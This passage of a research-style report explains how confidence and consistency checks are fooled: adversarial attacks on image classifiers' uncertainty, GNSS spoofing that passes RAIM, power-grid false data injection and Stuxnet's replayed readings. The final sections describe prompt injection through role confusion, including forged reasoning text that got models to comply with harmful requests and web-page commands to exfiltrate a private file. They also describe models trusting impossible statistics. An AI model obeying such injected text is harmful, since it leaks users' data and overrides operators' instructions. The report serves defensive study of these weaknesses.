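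DUQ's 72% on house numbers was largely due to the small limit. When Zeng and colleagues roughly doubled the limit to 0.031, DUQ rejected only 13%, and at 0.063 it rejected 4%. DUE still rejected about 80% at both limits. It may really resist the attack, or the search may have missed changes that would work. A better attack might succeed where this one failed, so the rejection rates in the table are best read as upper bounds.

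Attackers can also reverse the order in which a rule rejects pictures. Ledda and colleagues gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 a mix of 600 CIFAR-10 pictures and 900 unfamiliar pictures from CIFAR-100. Before the attack, the rule used uncertainty measures to reject the unfamiliar pictures first. As the attack altered the unfamiliar pictures more, the rule eventually began to reject familiar pictures first.

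### Unrecognisable pictures that keep their label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, sets a minimum size for the attacker's change instead of a maximum. The attack keeps the classifier's original answer by lowering its loss for the original label at each step. Starting from a picture of a cat, for example, the search produces coloured noise that the network still confidently calls a cat.

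Researchers would normally still count the answer as correct, because it matches the label of the original picture. Accuracy remains at 100% and confidence at almost 1, so calibration appears perfect. But the reliable condition no longer holds, because the picture no longer shows a recognisable animal.

Borji measured this loss in a pilot with five people. They identified 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, which are tiny and hard to recognise even when clean. When the pictures were altered most, they identified 8% and chose "cannot tell" on 83% of trials. The decline is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because they come from only 12 judgements.

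On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, checks based on confidence or on the overall level of the class scores flagged none of these pictures, because the network's final output looked normal. A Mahalanobis check flagged all of them. This check measures how far a picture's internal representation is from the average for its class, allowing for how much familiar pictures vary in each direction.

Borji then added the distance *d* to the attacker's objective:

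$$\min_{x'}\; L(x',\, y) + \lambda\, d(x') \quad \text{with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \ge \varepsilon_l$$

Here *x′* is the altered picture and ε<sub>l</sub> is the smallest change allowed. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and was about 12 in this test. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of this size would alter each value by about a fifth of its range.

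With λ at 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while every picture kept its original label and the changes were as large as before. With λ at 0.05, only 77% of pictures kept their label, and the confidence check flagged 34% of them. Too much weight on one indicator had disturbed another, which the attacker could avoid by choosing a smaller weight. This λ can't be compared with the weights in the TriScore table because Borji did not scale the two slopes to equal length.

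The detection rate of a second Mahalanobis check, fitted to different data, also fell to 0%. The attacker therefore needed to know what kind of check the operator used but not its exact settings. On a small vision transformer, a different type of network, the check caught only 43–50% of the pictures even when the attack was not designed to evade it, compared with 100% on the original network.

These pictures worked much less well on networks other than the one used to make them. On CIFAR-10, a second network gave the original label to 50% of the pictures made on the first, and the first gave it to 23% of those made on the second. With two large ImageNet networks, the figure was 10%. An attacker without access to the target, or to a very similar network, would find this attack much harder than ACE.

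### Making correct answers look doubtful

An attacker may instead want the operator to ignore a system that works. Ledda and colleagues write this underconfidence attack as the same search with the sign reversed. They classify it as an attack on availability because it makes the system less usable, whereas lowering uncertainty attacks integrity. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a model's uncertainty to decide which tumour scans need a closer look. If every scan seems uncertain, the doctor has to examine them all closely, and the model no longer saves any time.

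If the indicator is softmax confidence, making a correct answer look unreliable never requires a larger change than an ordinary adversarial example. Suppose a small change makes the classifier call a fox a badger. If the attacker applies the change gradually, at some point the answer switches from fox to another class. The two leading classes are tied there, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. Just before that point, the answer is still "fox", but the confidence is far below a threshold of 0.95, and the picture has changed less than it would for the wrong answer.

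In the wildlife camera example, a threshold of 0.95 sends 205 of 1,000 pictures to a person. If an attacker pushed the confidence for half of the 780 correctly accepted pictures below the threshold, the person would receive 595. No more pictures would be misfiled, but the person's work would almost triple.

There is less direct evidence on this aim than on the others. Ledda and colleagues tested only attacks that lower uncertainty and left attacks that raise it to future work. ACE reduces confidence in right answers, but it also raises confidence in wrong ones, and the published error rates combine the two effects.

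### Confidence stated in words

A language model can state its confidence, for example by writing that it is 90% sure. If a program accepts answers with a stated confidence above 90%, an attacker again wants both a wrong answer and a high number. Wording can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so the attacker might replace words or rearrange a question, submit each version, and keep the ones that bring the model closer to both aims. The limit is then on how far the meaning may change, which is harder to measure than a change in pixels.

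When a model states its confidence as a number, it generates that number from everything in its input, just as it generates the answer. An attacker who can add text to the input might influence the number directly, without changing the question. Asking the model to state its confidence therefore doesn't provide an independent check on the answer.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to include attacks in the training. For each training picture, a search finds the small change that raises the loss the most, and the engineers then adjust the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the altered picture:

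$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over the training data. This *adversarial training* teaches the network to give the right answer throughout a small region around each picture. With ten steps in the inner search, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

A network can meet this objective fairly well and still have an unreliable indicator. ACE never changes the network's answer, so it can work inside the region where adversarial training has kept that answer stable. Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on an adversarially trained network and concluded that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection.

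Borji also found that an adversarially trained network was right on only 74% of the clean pictures that the undefended network classified perfectly. Under an ordinary attack, it was right 45% of the time, compared with 0% for the undefended network. But the attack that changes a picture greatly while preserving its label still succeeded on every picture, because the defence covers small changes that alter the label.

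Adversarial training did better against pictures unlike the training data. Zeng and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained ensembles on pictures of house numbers. The table shows the share of these pictures that the ensembles rejected as the attacker's pixel limit increased.

| Ensemble | Unaltered | Limit 0.016 | Limit 0.031 | Limit 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53% | 39–43% | 59% | 76% |
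| Trained against changes of 0.016 | 93% | 65% | 48% | 42% |
| Trained against changes of about 0.031 | 98% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

(The paper gives both 39% and 43% for the ordinary ensemble at the smallest limit.)

The adversarially trained ensembles rejected far more house numbers even without an attack, and the one trained against larger changes resisted the attack better. However, Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles with a single step, as they had in training, while the attacks on DUQ, DUE and SNGP used ten. The 90% is therefore not directly comparable with SNGP's 2%, and a stronger attack might reduce it considerably. The single-step attack also seems to have been weak, because the ordinary ensemble rejected more pictures as the limit grew. One large step probably overshot the region of high confidence.

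These tests used only foreign pictures, so they don't show how many familiar pictures the trained ensembles would also reject. A network that is less confident about everything would score well in the table but send many more familiar pictures to the fallback. An operator would need to measure those false alarms before deciding whether the protection was worthwhile.

Engineers can also train a model directly to resist attacks that raise its confidence. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images, but it hardly helped with photographs of other objects. The protection depends on which kinds of unfamiliar images the engineers include in training, and an attacker can start from a different kind.

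## How do false signals pass a sensor's consistency check?

A satellite navigation receiver picks up signals from more satellites than it needs to work out its position, so it can use the extra ones to check whether all the signals agree. This check is good at catching a single faulty satellite, but it can't catch a complete set of false signals that agree with one another.

### From ranges to a position

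Each satellite in a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, broadcasts its orbit and the time. The receiver records the signal's arrival time and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a range. Its clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of one microsecond shifts every range by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the clock error.

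Ranges from four satellites are just enough to calculate a receiver's position and clock error. They leave nothing to check, because almost any four numbers fit some position and clock error. A fifth range has to agree with the other four, and *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM) is based on this agreement. *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2024) explains that RAIM needs five satellites to detect one fault and six to identify the faulty satellite, and that its designers did not intend it as a security measure.

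RAIM is a trust rule. Its indicator is agreement between the ranges, and its reliable condition is that the ranges come from genuine, working satellites. If the ranges disagree, the fallback is to warn the crew or switch to another means of navigation.

Close to an approximate position, the ranges depend almost linearly on the four unknowns. Let *y* be the measured ranges minus the ranges expected at the approximate position, *x* the corrections to the four unknowns, and *e* the random measurement error. The geometry matrix *H* has one row per satellite, which gives the change in that satellite's range when each unknown changes by one unit. Then

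$$y = Hx + e$$

The receiver picks the solution that fits the ranges best, in the sense of least squares, and computes what is left over, the residual *r*:

$$\hat{x} = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top y, \qquad r = y - H\hat{x} = \left(I - H(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top\right)y$$

RAIM raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold. According to Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues in *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft*, engineers choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and calculate the threshold from the ordinary measurement noise. This limits how often genuine ranges fail the test, but not how often false ranges pass.

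Suppose someone adds *Hδ* to the ranges, where *δ* is any change in position and clock error. The new solution and residual are

$$\hat{x}' = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top(y + H\delta) = \hat{x} + \delta$$

$$r' = (y + H\delta) - H(\hat{x} + \delta) = r$$

The computed position moves by *δ*, and the residual stays exactly the same. The linear approximation breaks down over long distances, but the result does not depend on it. The residual measures only whether some position fits the ranges, and if the false ranges are the exact distances from a false position, they fit that position as well as genuine ranges fit the true one.

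Adding satellites does not remove this blind spot. With eight satellites, the range errors can vary in eight independent ways. Four of these change the residual, and the other four change only the solution. With twenty satellites, sixteen change the residual, but four still do not. As with a checksum, a random fault will almost always be detected, but an attacker can compute an error that leaves the residual unchanged.

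Any four genuine satellites normally determine the true position and clock error, so if the receiver still uses four of them, a large false shift in position or time will show up in the residual. To pass the check with such a shift, the attacker has to replace enough signals that no more than three genuine ones remain.

### An example on a line

Suppose a receiver's true position is 40 on a straight line with beacons at −50, 0, 100 and 150. The two beacons on each side are 50 apart, so their readings should differ by 50 wherever the receiver is between 0 and 100.

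| Readings | Beacon −50 | Beacon 0 | Beacon 100 | Beacon 150 | Left difference | Right difference | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position, 40 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 110 | 50 | 50 | Pass |
| False position, 55 | 105 | 55 | 45 | 95 | 50 | 50 | Pass |
| One false reading | 90 | 55 | 60 | 110 | 35 | 50 | Fail |
| Two false readings | 105 | 55 | 60 | 110 | 50 | 50 | Pass |

Moving right by one unit adds 1 to both left-hand readings and subtracts 1 from both right-hand readings. A false move of 15 units to the right therefore adds (15, 15, −15, −15), which is *Hδ* in this example.

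In the last row, only the two left-hand readings are false. If the receiver knew the exact time, it would detect an error, because the readings of 55 and 60 should add up to 100, the distance between the two inner beacons. A receiver that also has to solve for its clock error can attribute the extra 15 to that error. It computes a position of 47.5 and a clock error worth 7.5 units, which fit all four readings exactly. Real satellites rarely line up this way, but a false signal can still shift the computed time as well as the position.

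Suppose genuine readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the engineers accept one false alarm in a thousand checks. The threshold for the sum of the squared residuals is then about 13.8. Without random errors, the single false reading in the table gives a sum of 112.5, far above the threshold. One reading could be wrong by about 5 units and still pass, but would move the computed position by only 1.3 units. The consistent set in the second row moves it by 15 units and adds nothing to the sum.

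### Signals that agree

Psiaki and Humphreys write in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* that a consistent set of false ranges is straightforward to calculate and that any good GNSS signal simulator can produce one. A US transportation report warned in 2001 that subtle spoofing might get around RAIM. Researchers paid little attention until Humphreys and others built a working spoofer, tested it on a commercial receiver, and published the work in 2008.

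A device can also transmit a consistent set of signals without calculating them, by picking up genuine signals with one antenna and rebroadcasting them. The set is consistent because the signals arrived together at that antenna. A receiver that accepts them computes the antenna's position instead of its own, with a clock that runs slightly behind. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, notes that repair shops at airports sometimes accidentally rebroadcast GNSS signals. RAIM cannot distinguish these accidental rebroadcasts from spoofing, or either of them from normal operation.

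Ranges can also agree on an impossible position. In one test, false signals made a cruising yacht appear to travel under Italy, 23 km below sea level, at more than 900 knots. The crew noticed easily because the yacht could not exceed 16 knots. In less dramatic tests, researchers steered a yacht off course and sent a hovering drone into an unplanned dive.

### The same blind spot in power grids

Control centres for power grids also use least squares. Meters report the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus, a junction where lines meet, and the power flowing along each line. Software uses these readings to estimate the state of the grid, which in a simplified model is the phase angle of the voltage at each bus. It raises an alarm if the residual, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies, is too large.

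Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker who adds *Hc* to the readings shifts the estimate by *c* and leaves the residual unchanged. *H* describes the grid's layout and electrical properties. Engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that mask one another, but those methods used the same residual test to detect errors.

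The attacker may need to falsify only a few meters, because changing the phase angle at one bus affects only the readings on that bus, its lines and its immediate neighbours. Moving a GNSS receiver, by contrast, changes its range to nearly every satellite. Liu and colleagues simulated five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, and in each one four false readings were enough to cause some undetected error. Four readings depend on a bus at the end of a single line: the power at the bus, the power at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line.

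Causing a particular error required falsifying more meters. On the 300-bus grid, the attacker could put a chosen error into any one phase angle by falsifying at most 27 of the 1,122 meters, if other angles could change too. An attacker who could not choose which meters to falsify needed many more. With a random 30% of the meters, the attacker could cause some undetected error in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and about 10% on the 118-bus grid.

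These simulations make the attack look easier than it would be in practice, because the attacker knows the grid's configuration and can alter the meters or their data. Liu and colleagues call these strong requirements. They also used a simplified linear model. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) extends the attack to the full nonlinear equations. Readings that satisfy those equations for a false state still can't be detected from the residual, but they are harder to construct.

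### Replayed readings in Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, imitated normal operation by replaying readings recorded while the plant was running normally. It therefore didn't need to calculate false readings that would pass the check.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an early version of Stuxnet that attacked a centrifuge plant's protection system. The system was supposed to open a valve and release excess gas if the pressure in a group of centrifuges rose above a set level. Each infected controller could manage valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges. Stuxnet cut the plant's own control program off from the real sensors and valves. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them back in a loop during the attack, so the control room saw normal pressures. The security company Symantec also reported that the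 malware replayed normal values, and that it blocked operators from changing the valve settings.

The recorded readings would pass almost any test of whether the sensors agree, because they came from a working plant and contained realistic noise. In the power-grid attack, the false readings have to fit the genuine ones that remain, so the attacker must know *H*. Stuxnet could simply replay old values, because it controlled the point through which the readings reached the control program and the operators.

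A recording's weakness is that it shows old readings. Real noise doesn't repeat exactly every 21 seconds, so a program that compared current readings with earlier ones might detect the loop. A pressure gauge with its own wiring and display would show the true value if the malware could not reach it. Operators could also make a small change to the process and see whether the readings respond.

The malware's code shows what the attackers intended, but not how well the attack worked. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

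### Signal power and distortion

A GNSS receiver can measure properties of a signal that RAIM does not check, such as its power. Genuine signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and a false signal usually has to be stronger to take over a receiver. Psiaki and Humphreys recommend watching for a sudden rise in total received power of more than 1 or 2 decibels (roughly 25% to 60%), which they consider an obvious, inexpensive defence.

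If an attacker makes the false signals only slightly stronger than the genuine ones, the two interfere. The receiver times each signal by comparing it with a stored copy, and the interference distorts the result. The receiver can look for this distortion, but reflections from buildings and other surfaces cause similar effects. The distortion also disappears once the false signal's timing has moved far enough from the genuine signal's, so the receiver has only a short time to detect it.

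Power and distortion checks work well together because a spoofer has trouble passing both. A stronger false signal hides the distortion but is easier to notice, while a weaker one is harder to notice but leaves more distortion. A spoofer can avoid this trade-off by also cancelling the genuine signals, but it must match their strength and phase very closely at the victim's antenna. The attack on TriScore involved no such trade-off, since small pixel changes could satisfy all of that detector's signals at once.

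### Direction of arrival

Satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. A receiver with several antennas can detect this by measuring each signal's direction, because a radio wave reaches each antenna at a slightly different point in its cycle. A good receiver measures that difference to about one-fortieth of a cycle, or 5 mm for the main civilian GPS signal. With antennas 10 cm apart, this gives the direction to within about 3 degrees.

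The receiver can check whether the signals come from where the satellites should be. An attacker can't pass this check by changing the ranges. To imitate the directions, they would need several transmitters in plausible places around the victim, which is expensive and awkward. One two-antenna system detected spoofing in real time aboard a yacht.

Psiaki and Humphreys rated 13 defences against 13 kinds of attack. The table shows some of their ratings. "Medium" includes cases where detection depends on the circumstances. The three attacks on the right use a spoofer that also receives the genuine signals, so it can align its own signals with them.

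| Defence | Rebroadcast from one antenna | Signal simulator | Aligned spoofer | Aligned, cancels genuine signals | Aligned, several transmitters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIM | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Power and sudden jumps | Medium | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Distortion | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Clock and position drift | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
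| Power, jumps, distortion and drift | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Several antennas | High | High | High | High | Medium |

RAIM was rated low against all 13 attacks, including the eight not shown here. The combination in the fifth row was rated high against nine of the 13 and medium against the other four. It might need little or no new hardware. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured detection rates, and they don't show how often each defence would reject genuine signals.

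### Cross-checks against motion and time

Drift checks test whether the receiver's position and clock are changing plausibly. Even a cheap clock drifts within known limits, so a sudden jump in the clock error is suspicious. To check position, the receiver can use an inertial navigation system, which measures acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. If wind pushes an aircraft upward, the inertial sensors respond immediately. False GNSS signals won't show the same movement unless the attacker can track the aircraft and copy its motion.

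Inertial systems slowly accumulate errors, so aircraft commonly use GNSS to correct them. An attacker can shift the GNSS position so gradually that the discrepancy looks like ordinary inertial drift. The correction then pulls the inertial estimate towards the false position, so the inertial and GNSS positions continue to agree.

Tanıl and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on a Boeing 747 during its final approach and measured the probability that its altitude error would exceed 10 metres without an alarm. The attacker knew the error characteristics of the aircraft's sensors and chose the false signals that were hardest to detect. When the attacker also had perfect, instant knowledge of the aircraft's position, the probability depended heavily on how long the attack lasted. When the system used two GNSS measurements a second, the probability was below one in ten million for attacks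 shorter than 135 seconds and about six in a million at 140 seconds. Longer attacks eventually succeeded almost every time.

However, the probability stayed below one in a billion if the attacker's measurements of the aircraft's altitude had a typical error of more than 4 mm. Tanıl and colleagues consider tracking more precise than this unrealistic with existing laser, radar or camera systems. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation of an aircraft with very accurate inertial sensors. A phone or a small drone has much poorer ones, which would make it easier for an attacker to hide a false movement.

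A phone can check its GNSS position against other signals, such as Wi-Fi and cellular transmissions. Earlier methods generally relied on these being genuine, but an attacker can also set up false Wi-Fi access points and cellular base stations. Liu and Papadimitratos compute positions from many different subsets of the available signals, smooth them using motion sensors, and raise an alarm if the GNSS position is unlikely given the rest. In tests on data from a district of Stockholm, their method detected spoofing more accurately than the methods they compared it with. It still needs enough genuine signals, so an attacker who falsifies most of the signals in a coordinated way could remain undetected.

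### Aviation in 2026

When Psiaki and Humphreys wrote their survey, they knew of no confirmed malicious attack using the type of coordinated spoofer they had studied, and of no commercial civilian receiver that could defend against one. False signals have since become a routine problem for airlines, because airliners pick up signals that militaries and allied groups transmit mainly to misdirect drones and missiles.

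Monitoring software on 886 Boeing 777s and 787s recorded GPS problems on 90,532 of 305,510 flights, or about 30%, between June 2024 and May 2025, according to *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a Boeing presentation on radio interference. The rate was 77% in the airspace controlled from Ankara and 71% around St Petersburg. On 92% of the affected flights, the receivers recovered before landing.

Not all of these events were spoofing. Loss of GPS, which usually suggests jamming, accounted for 72% of the affected flights. Another 19% had position errors, and 9% had date or time errors. These last two groups total about 25,000 flights, or one in twelve of all the flights counted, including unaffected ones. That is only a rough guide to how common spoofing was, because the position group also includes flights whose receivers reported very uncertain altitudes, and because spoofing can also cause a loss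 of GPS.

*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, CNN, April 2026) reports that a company that tracks GPS interference estimates about 900 flights are affected a day. Boeing's 886 aircraft alone averaged about 270 a day in the earlier period, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025, or about 140 a month, and 421 in the first two months of 2026, or about 210 a month, although pilots may also have become more likely to report it.

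False terrain warnings are among the most serious effects. An aircraft's ground proximity warning system can use the GPS position to look up nearby terrain heights in a database. If the position is wrong, the system may issue a warning to pull up for a mountain that isn't there. Murphy reports that a European task force considers these false alerts the most severe risk in the cockpit, partly because a sudden climb in busy airspace could bring the aircraft close to others. Some pilots switch the warnings off in affected areas, and frequent false alarms may lead crews to distrust real ones.

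The same false position and time can spread to other equipment, including the aircraft's clocks, weather display and data links. Murphy notes that many functions use the system time without cross-checking it. Several displays may therefore agree only because they all take their data from the same GPS receiver.

Some aircraft systems compare GPS with other sensors. Murphy says these checks were designed for signal failures and their effectiveness is "unquantified for spoofing", and warns that the aircraft could receive misleading guidance without any alert. An engineer can estimate how often a satellite clock will fail and test whether the cross-check catches it, but that test doesn't give a detection rate for spoofing without a similar description of what a spoofer can do.

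Crews often notice the interference because it was not aimed at them. A signal meant to confuse a drone may move an airliner's displayed position by miles or change its clock. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, says that crews may still be unsure at first whether they face interference or a technical fault. A slow attack designed for a particular aircraft would produce fewer obvious signs, so the industry's experience so far is little evidence of how well crews would detect one.

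Interference can also affect a flight when the crew knows about it. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny, received "pull up" warnings and failed twice to land in fog. It turned back, lost its main controls and crashed, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles had caused the crash. The founder of the tracking company told CNN that interference was not the primary cause, but had prevented the aircraft from landing where it was supposed to.

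Manufacturers are updating receivers and terrain warning systems, and standards groups have begun work on antennas that can reject signals from unwanted directions. New receiver standards will support more satellite systems and frequencies, along with a more advanced form of RAIM. A spoofer will then have to falsify more signals, but a complete and consistent set of false signals would still pass the range check. Murphy's list of improvements also includes cryptographically signed navigation messages.

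Even with these improvements, Murphy expects aircraft to keep relying on inertial navigation and ground-based radio beacons when GPS is unreliable. These fallbacks must be available where the interference occurs. In 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month while the airport improved the ground-based equipment that pilots need to land without GPS.

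## Which cues do language models trust, and who can imitate them?

A navigation receiver can measure a signal's power and direction as well as its contents, but a language model usually receives only text. When an assistant built on a language model looks something up, the model receives one continuous stream containing the operator's instructions, the user's question, the fetched web pages and its own reasoning so far.

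Developers divide this stream with *role tags*, which label each part as system (the operator's instructions), user, assistant (the model's answers), reasoning, or tool (outside material such as web pages and files). The software around the model inserts the tags, and people who write messages or web pages should not be able to. Each role has a level of authority. System text outranks user text, and the model should use tool text as information but not follow instructions in it. The model should treat reasoning text as its own thinking and act on the conclusions.

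If this works, the model follows a trust rule. It acts on text as an instruction, or as its own conclusion, if the text appears to come from a source with enough authority. Otherwise it uses the text only as information. The reliable condition is that the text really comes from that source. An engineer wrote the wildlife camera's threshold, but the model learned its rule in training, so researchers need experiments to find out which cues the rule depends on.

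*Prompt injection* is a way to imitate those cues. An attacker puts text into a channel with little authority, such as a web page, and the model treats the text as if it had more authority.

### Role tags and writing style

A language model internally represents each *token*, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers that it uses in later steps. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from these numbers.

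The researchers trained the probe on passages of general web text, wrapping the same passages in each of the five role tags. Because the wording was identical, the probe could tell the classes apart only by the effect of the tags. In ordinary conversations, user messages have user tags but also sound like users, so a probe could have learned to recognise either. For every token, the trained probe gives a probability for each of the five roles.

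They first tried the probes on a short gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The conversation included the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The table shows the average probability of "reasoning" that the probe assigned to tokens in the reasoning passages.

| Tags on the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
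| No tags | 83% |
| User tags on everything | 85% |

When everything was in user tags, the probe gave the reasoning passages only a 2% probability of being user text. Tags must have some effect on the model's internal representation, or the probes could not have learned anything from the web text. But when a passage had a recognisable style, the style had more effect than the tag.

That was a single conversation with one model. In a larger test, Ye and colleagues put tool tags on user messages from 200 real conversations, which is roughly what happens when an agent opens a web page containing a sentence written like a user's request. On four models, the probes still gave "user" an average probability of 76–88%, and "tool" never reached 20%.

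The researchers call this *role confusion*: text that sounds like a role gets the authority of that role. To see whether it changes what models do, they took 313 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They added to each one a passage that imitated the style of the model's own reasoning and concluded that the model should answer. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025. Without the passage, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, three complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17–52%.

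Style mattered much more than the quality of the argument. Absurd reasons worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, but when another language model reworded the passages to keep the argument and remove the phrasing typical of reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The average "reasoning" probability from the probes also fell, from 79% for the original passages to 29% for the reworded ones. The models' genuine reasoning averaged 68%, lower than the original passages.

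Ye and colleagues also sorted 626 attempts by this probability. The success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. However, the set mixed original and reworded passages, so part of the trend comes from the rewording. The rewording may have changed something besides the apparent role, such as how persuasive the passage was.

Another experiment varied only the text around the attacker's command. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that also contained a command to send out a private file. As the probe's "user" probability for the command rose, the attack's success rate increased from 2% to 70%. Versions with a plain statement that the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by "user" probability.

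The "user" probability still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each version claimed. This makes role confusion a plausible cause of the agent's behaviour, though the surrounding text could affect compliance in some other way. A more direct test would change the internal representation while keeping the text the same.

Role confusion can also make a genuine operator instruction look less authoritative because it comes late in a long system prompt. In the probes, the probability of "system" falls steadily with a token's position, and adding more system tags along the way has no effect. This may explain why models tend to give less weight to the later parts of long system prompts.

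An attacker can imitate a style just by writing in it, but to forge a tag they would have to get past the software that inserts it. Developers can train models to be suspicious of known attacks, and the GPT-5 models were harder to fool. But Ye and colleagues argue that if a model can't tell forged reasoning from its own, it has to become more suspicious of both. The model's stated confidence doesn't help separate them, because forged text may influence that too.

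### Statistics that look rigorous

Even if a model identifies a text's role, it still has to determine how much weight to give the text's claims. For example, a user may ask for one estimate from several documents that disagree but all have the same tool tag. The model then needs other signs of which document to rely on.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested one such sign, the appearance of statistical rigour. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number: a senior figure, an outside institution, an analyst and a third-party reference. The number was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The researchers varied how the analyst presented an estimate and asked the model for its own. They measured the analyst's pull as

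$$\text{pull} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's, and *c* is the average of the other sources that took a side. A pull of 0 means that the model followed the others, and a pull of 1 means that it followed the analyst. In one chat, the others averaged about 82% retention and the analyst claimed 49%. A model that answers 55% has moved 27 of the 33 points towards the analyst, a pull of 0.82.

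In some versions, the analyst described a sensible method but reported statistics that the method could not produce. For example, the analyst claimed that a survey of 2,400 customers measured 75% retention with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. With that sample size, the interval would be about 3.5 percentage points wide, and narrowing it to 0.06 points would require about eight million customers.

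When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a sensible method greatly increased the analyst's influence on the models compared with a bare claim, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase, although they should have added nothing and would probably have made a careful reader trust the analyst less. Describing a method from an unrelated field gave the analyst hardly more influence than a bare claim, so the models were not fooled by every technical-sounding text.

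A precise number might have pulled the models' estimates towards it without making the analyst seem more credible. To check, Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst in 76–100% of cases when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7–36% when the analyst made a bare claim.

The models could often find the flaw when they reviewed the analyst's claim on its own. When asked for a statistical review, they criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. The models named the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. The flaw in the disease case was a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, which are too noisy to agree so closely. Five models named it 75–97% of the time, but GPT-5.4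 did so only 20% of the time. The advertising flaw was harder to see, and no model named it more than 23% of the time, so that case mainly shows that the models lacked the ability to find the flaw.

The 74% figure is pooled across cases with different results. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence when the analyst described a sensible method, averaged over all patterns of agreement. If the sources had equal influence, each share would be 25%.

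| Model | Retention: no statistics | Retention: valid | Retention: impossible | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
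| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention case, impossible statistics gave the analyst no extra influence with Opus or Sonnet and almost none with GPT-5.4. These models apparently discounted an interval they could recognise as wrong, although they still relied heavily on the analyst who reported it. In the disease case, impossible statistics influenced every model more than valid ones did, probably because a correlation of 0.97 would be stronger evidence if it were real. Five of the six models could usually identify this flaw on its own, so the disease case is the clearest evidence that models can fail to check a claim even when they are able to.

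The models sometimes mentioned the problem in their written reasoning. In the retention case, the three Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) questioned the interval in 15–29% of their reasoning passages, but still endorsed the analyst in 48–77% of those. In one passage, Sonnet called the interval suspicious and then moved most of the way to the analyst's figure.

Probes offer a possible explanation. On two of the models, a probe for telling valid from impossible statistics scored nearly 0.9 (0.5 is guessing) when the claim appeared alone, but only between 0.5 and 0.6 when the same claim appeared in the four-source chat. A similar probe for whether the method was appropriate scored 0.83 and 0.92 in the chat. Pradhan and Goley can't rule out that the models still represent the validity of the numbers in a form that these simple probes miss.

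### Warnings in the prompt

A general instruction to think critically did little to fix this. Telling the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced all six models' trust in impossible statistics, but it also reduced trust in valid ones. With Sonnet, the analyst's pull fell from 0.64 to 0.49 for impossible statistics and from 0.72 to 0.55 for valid ones.

The researchers also tried a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They call it deliberately unrealistic, because an operator would have to know the flaw in advance. The table shows the analyst's pull with and without this checklist when nobody else agreed with them.

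| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, no checklist | Valid, checklist |
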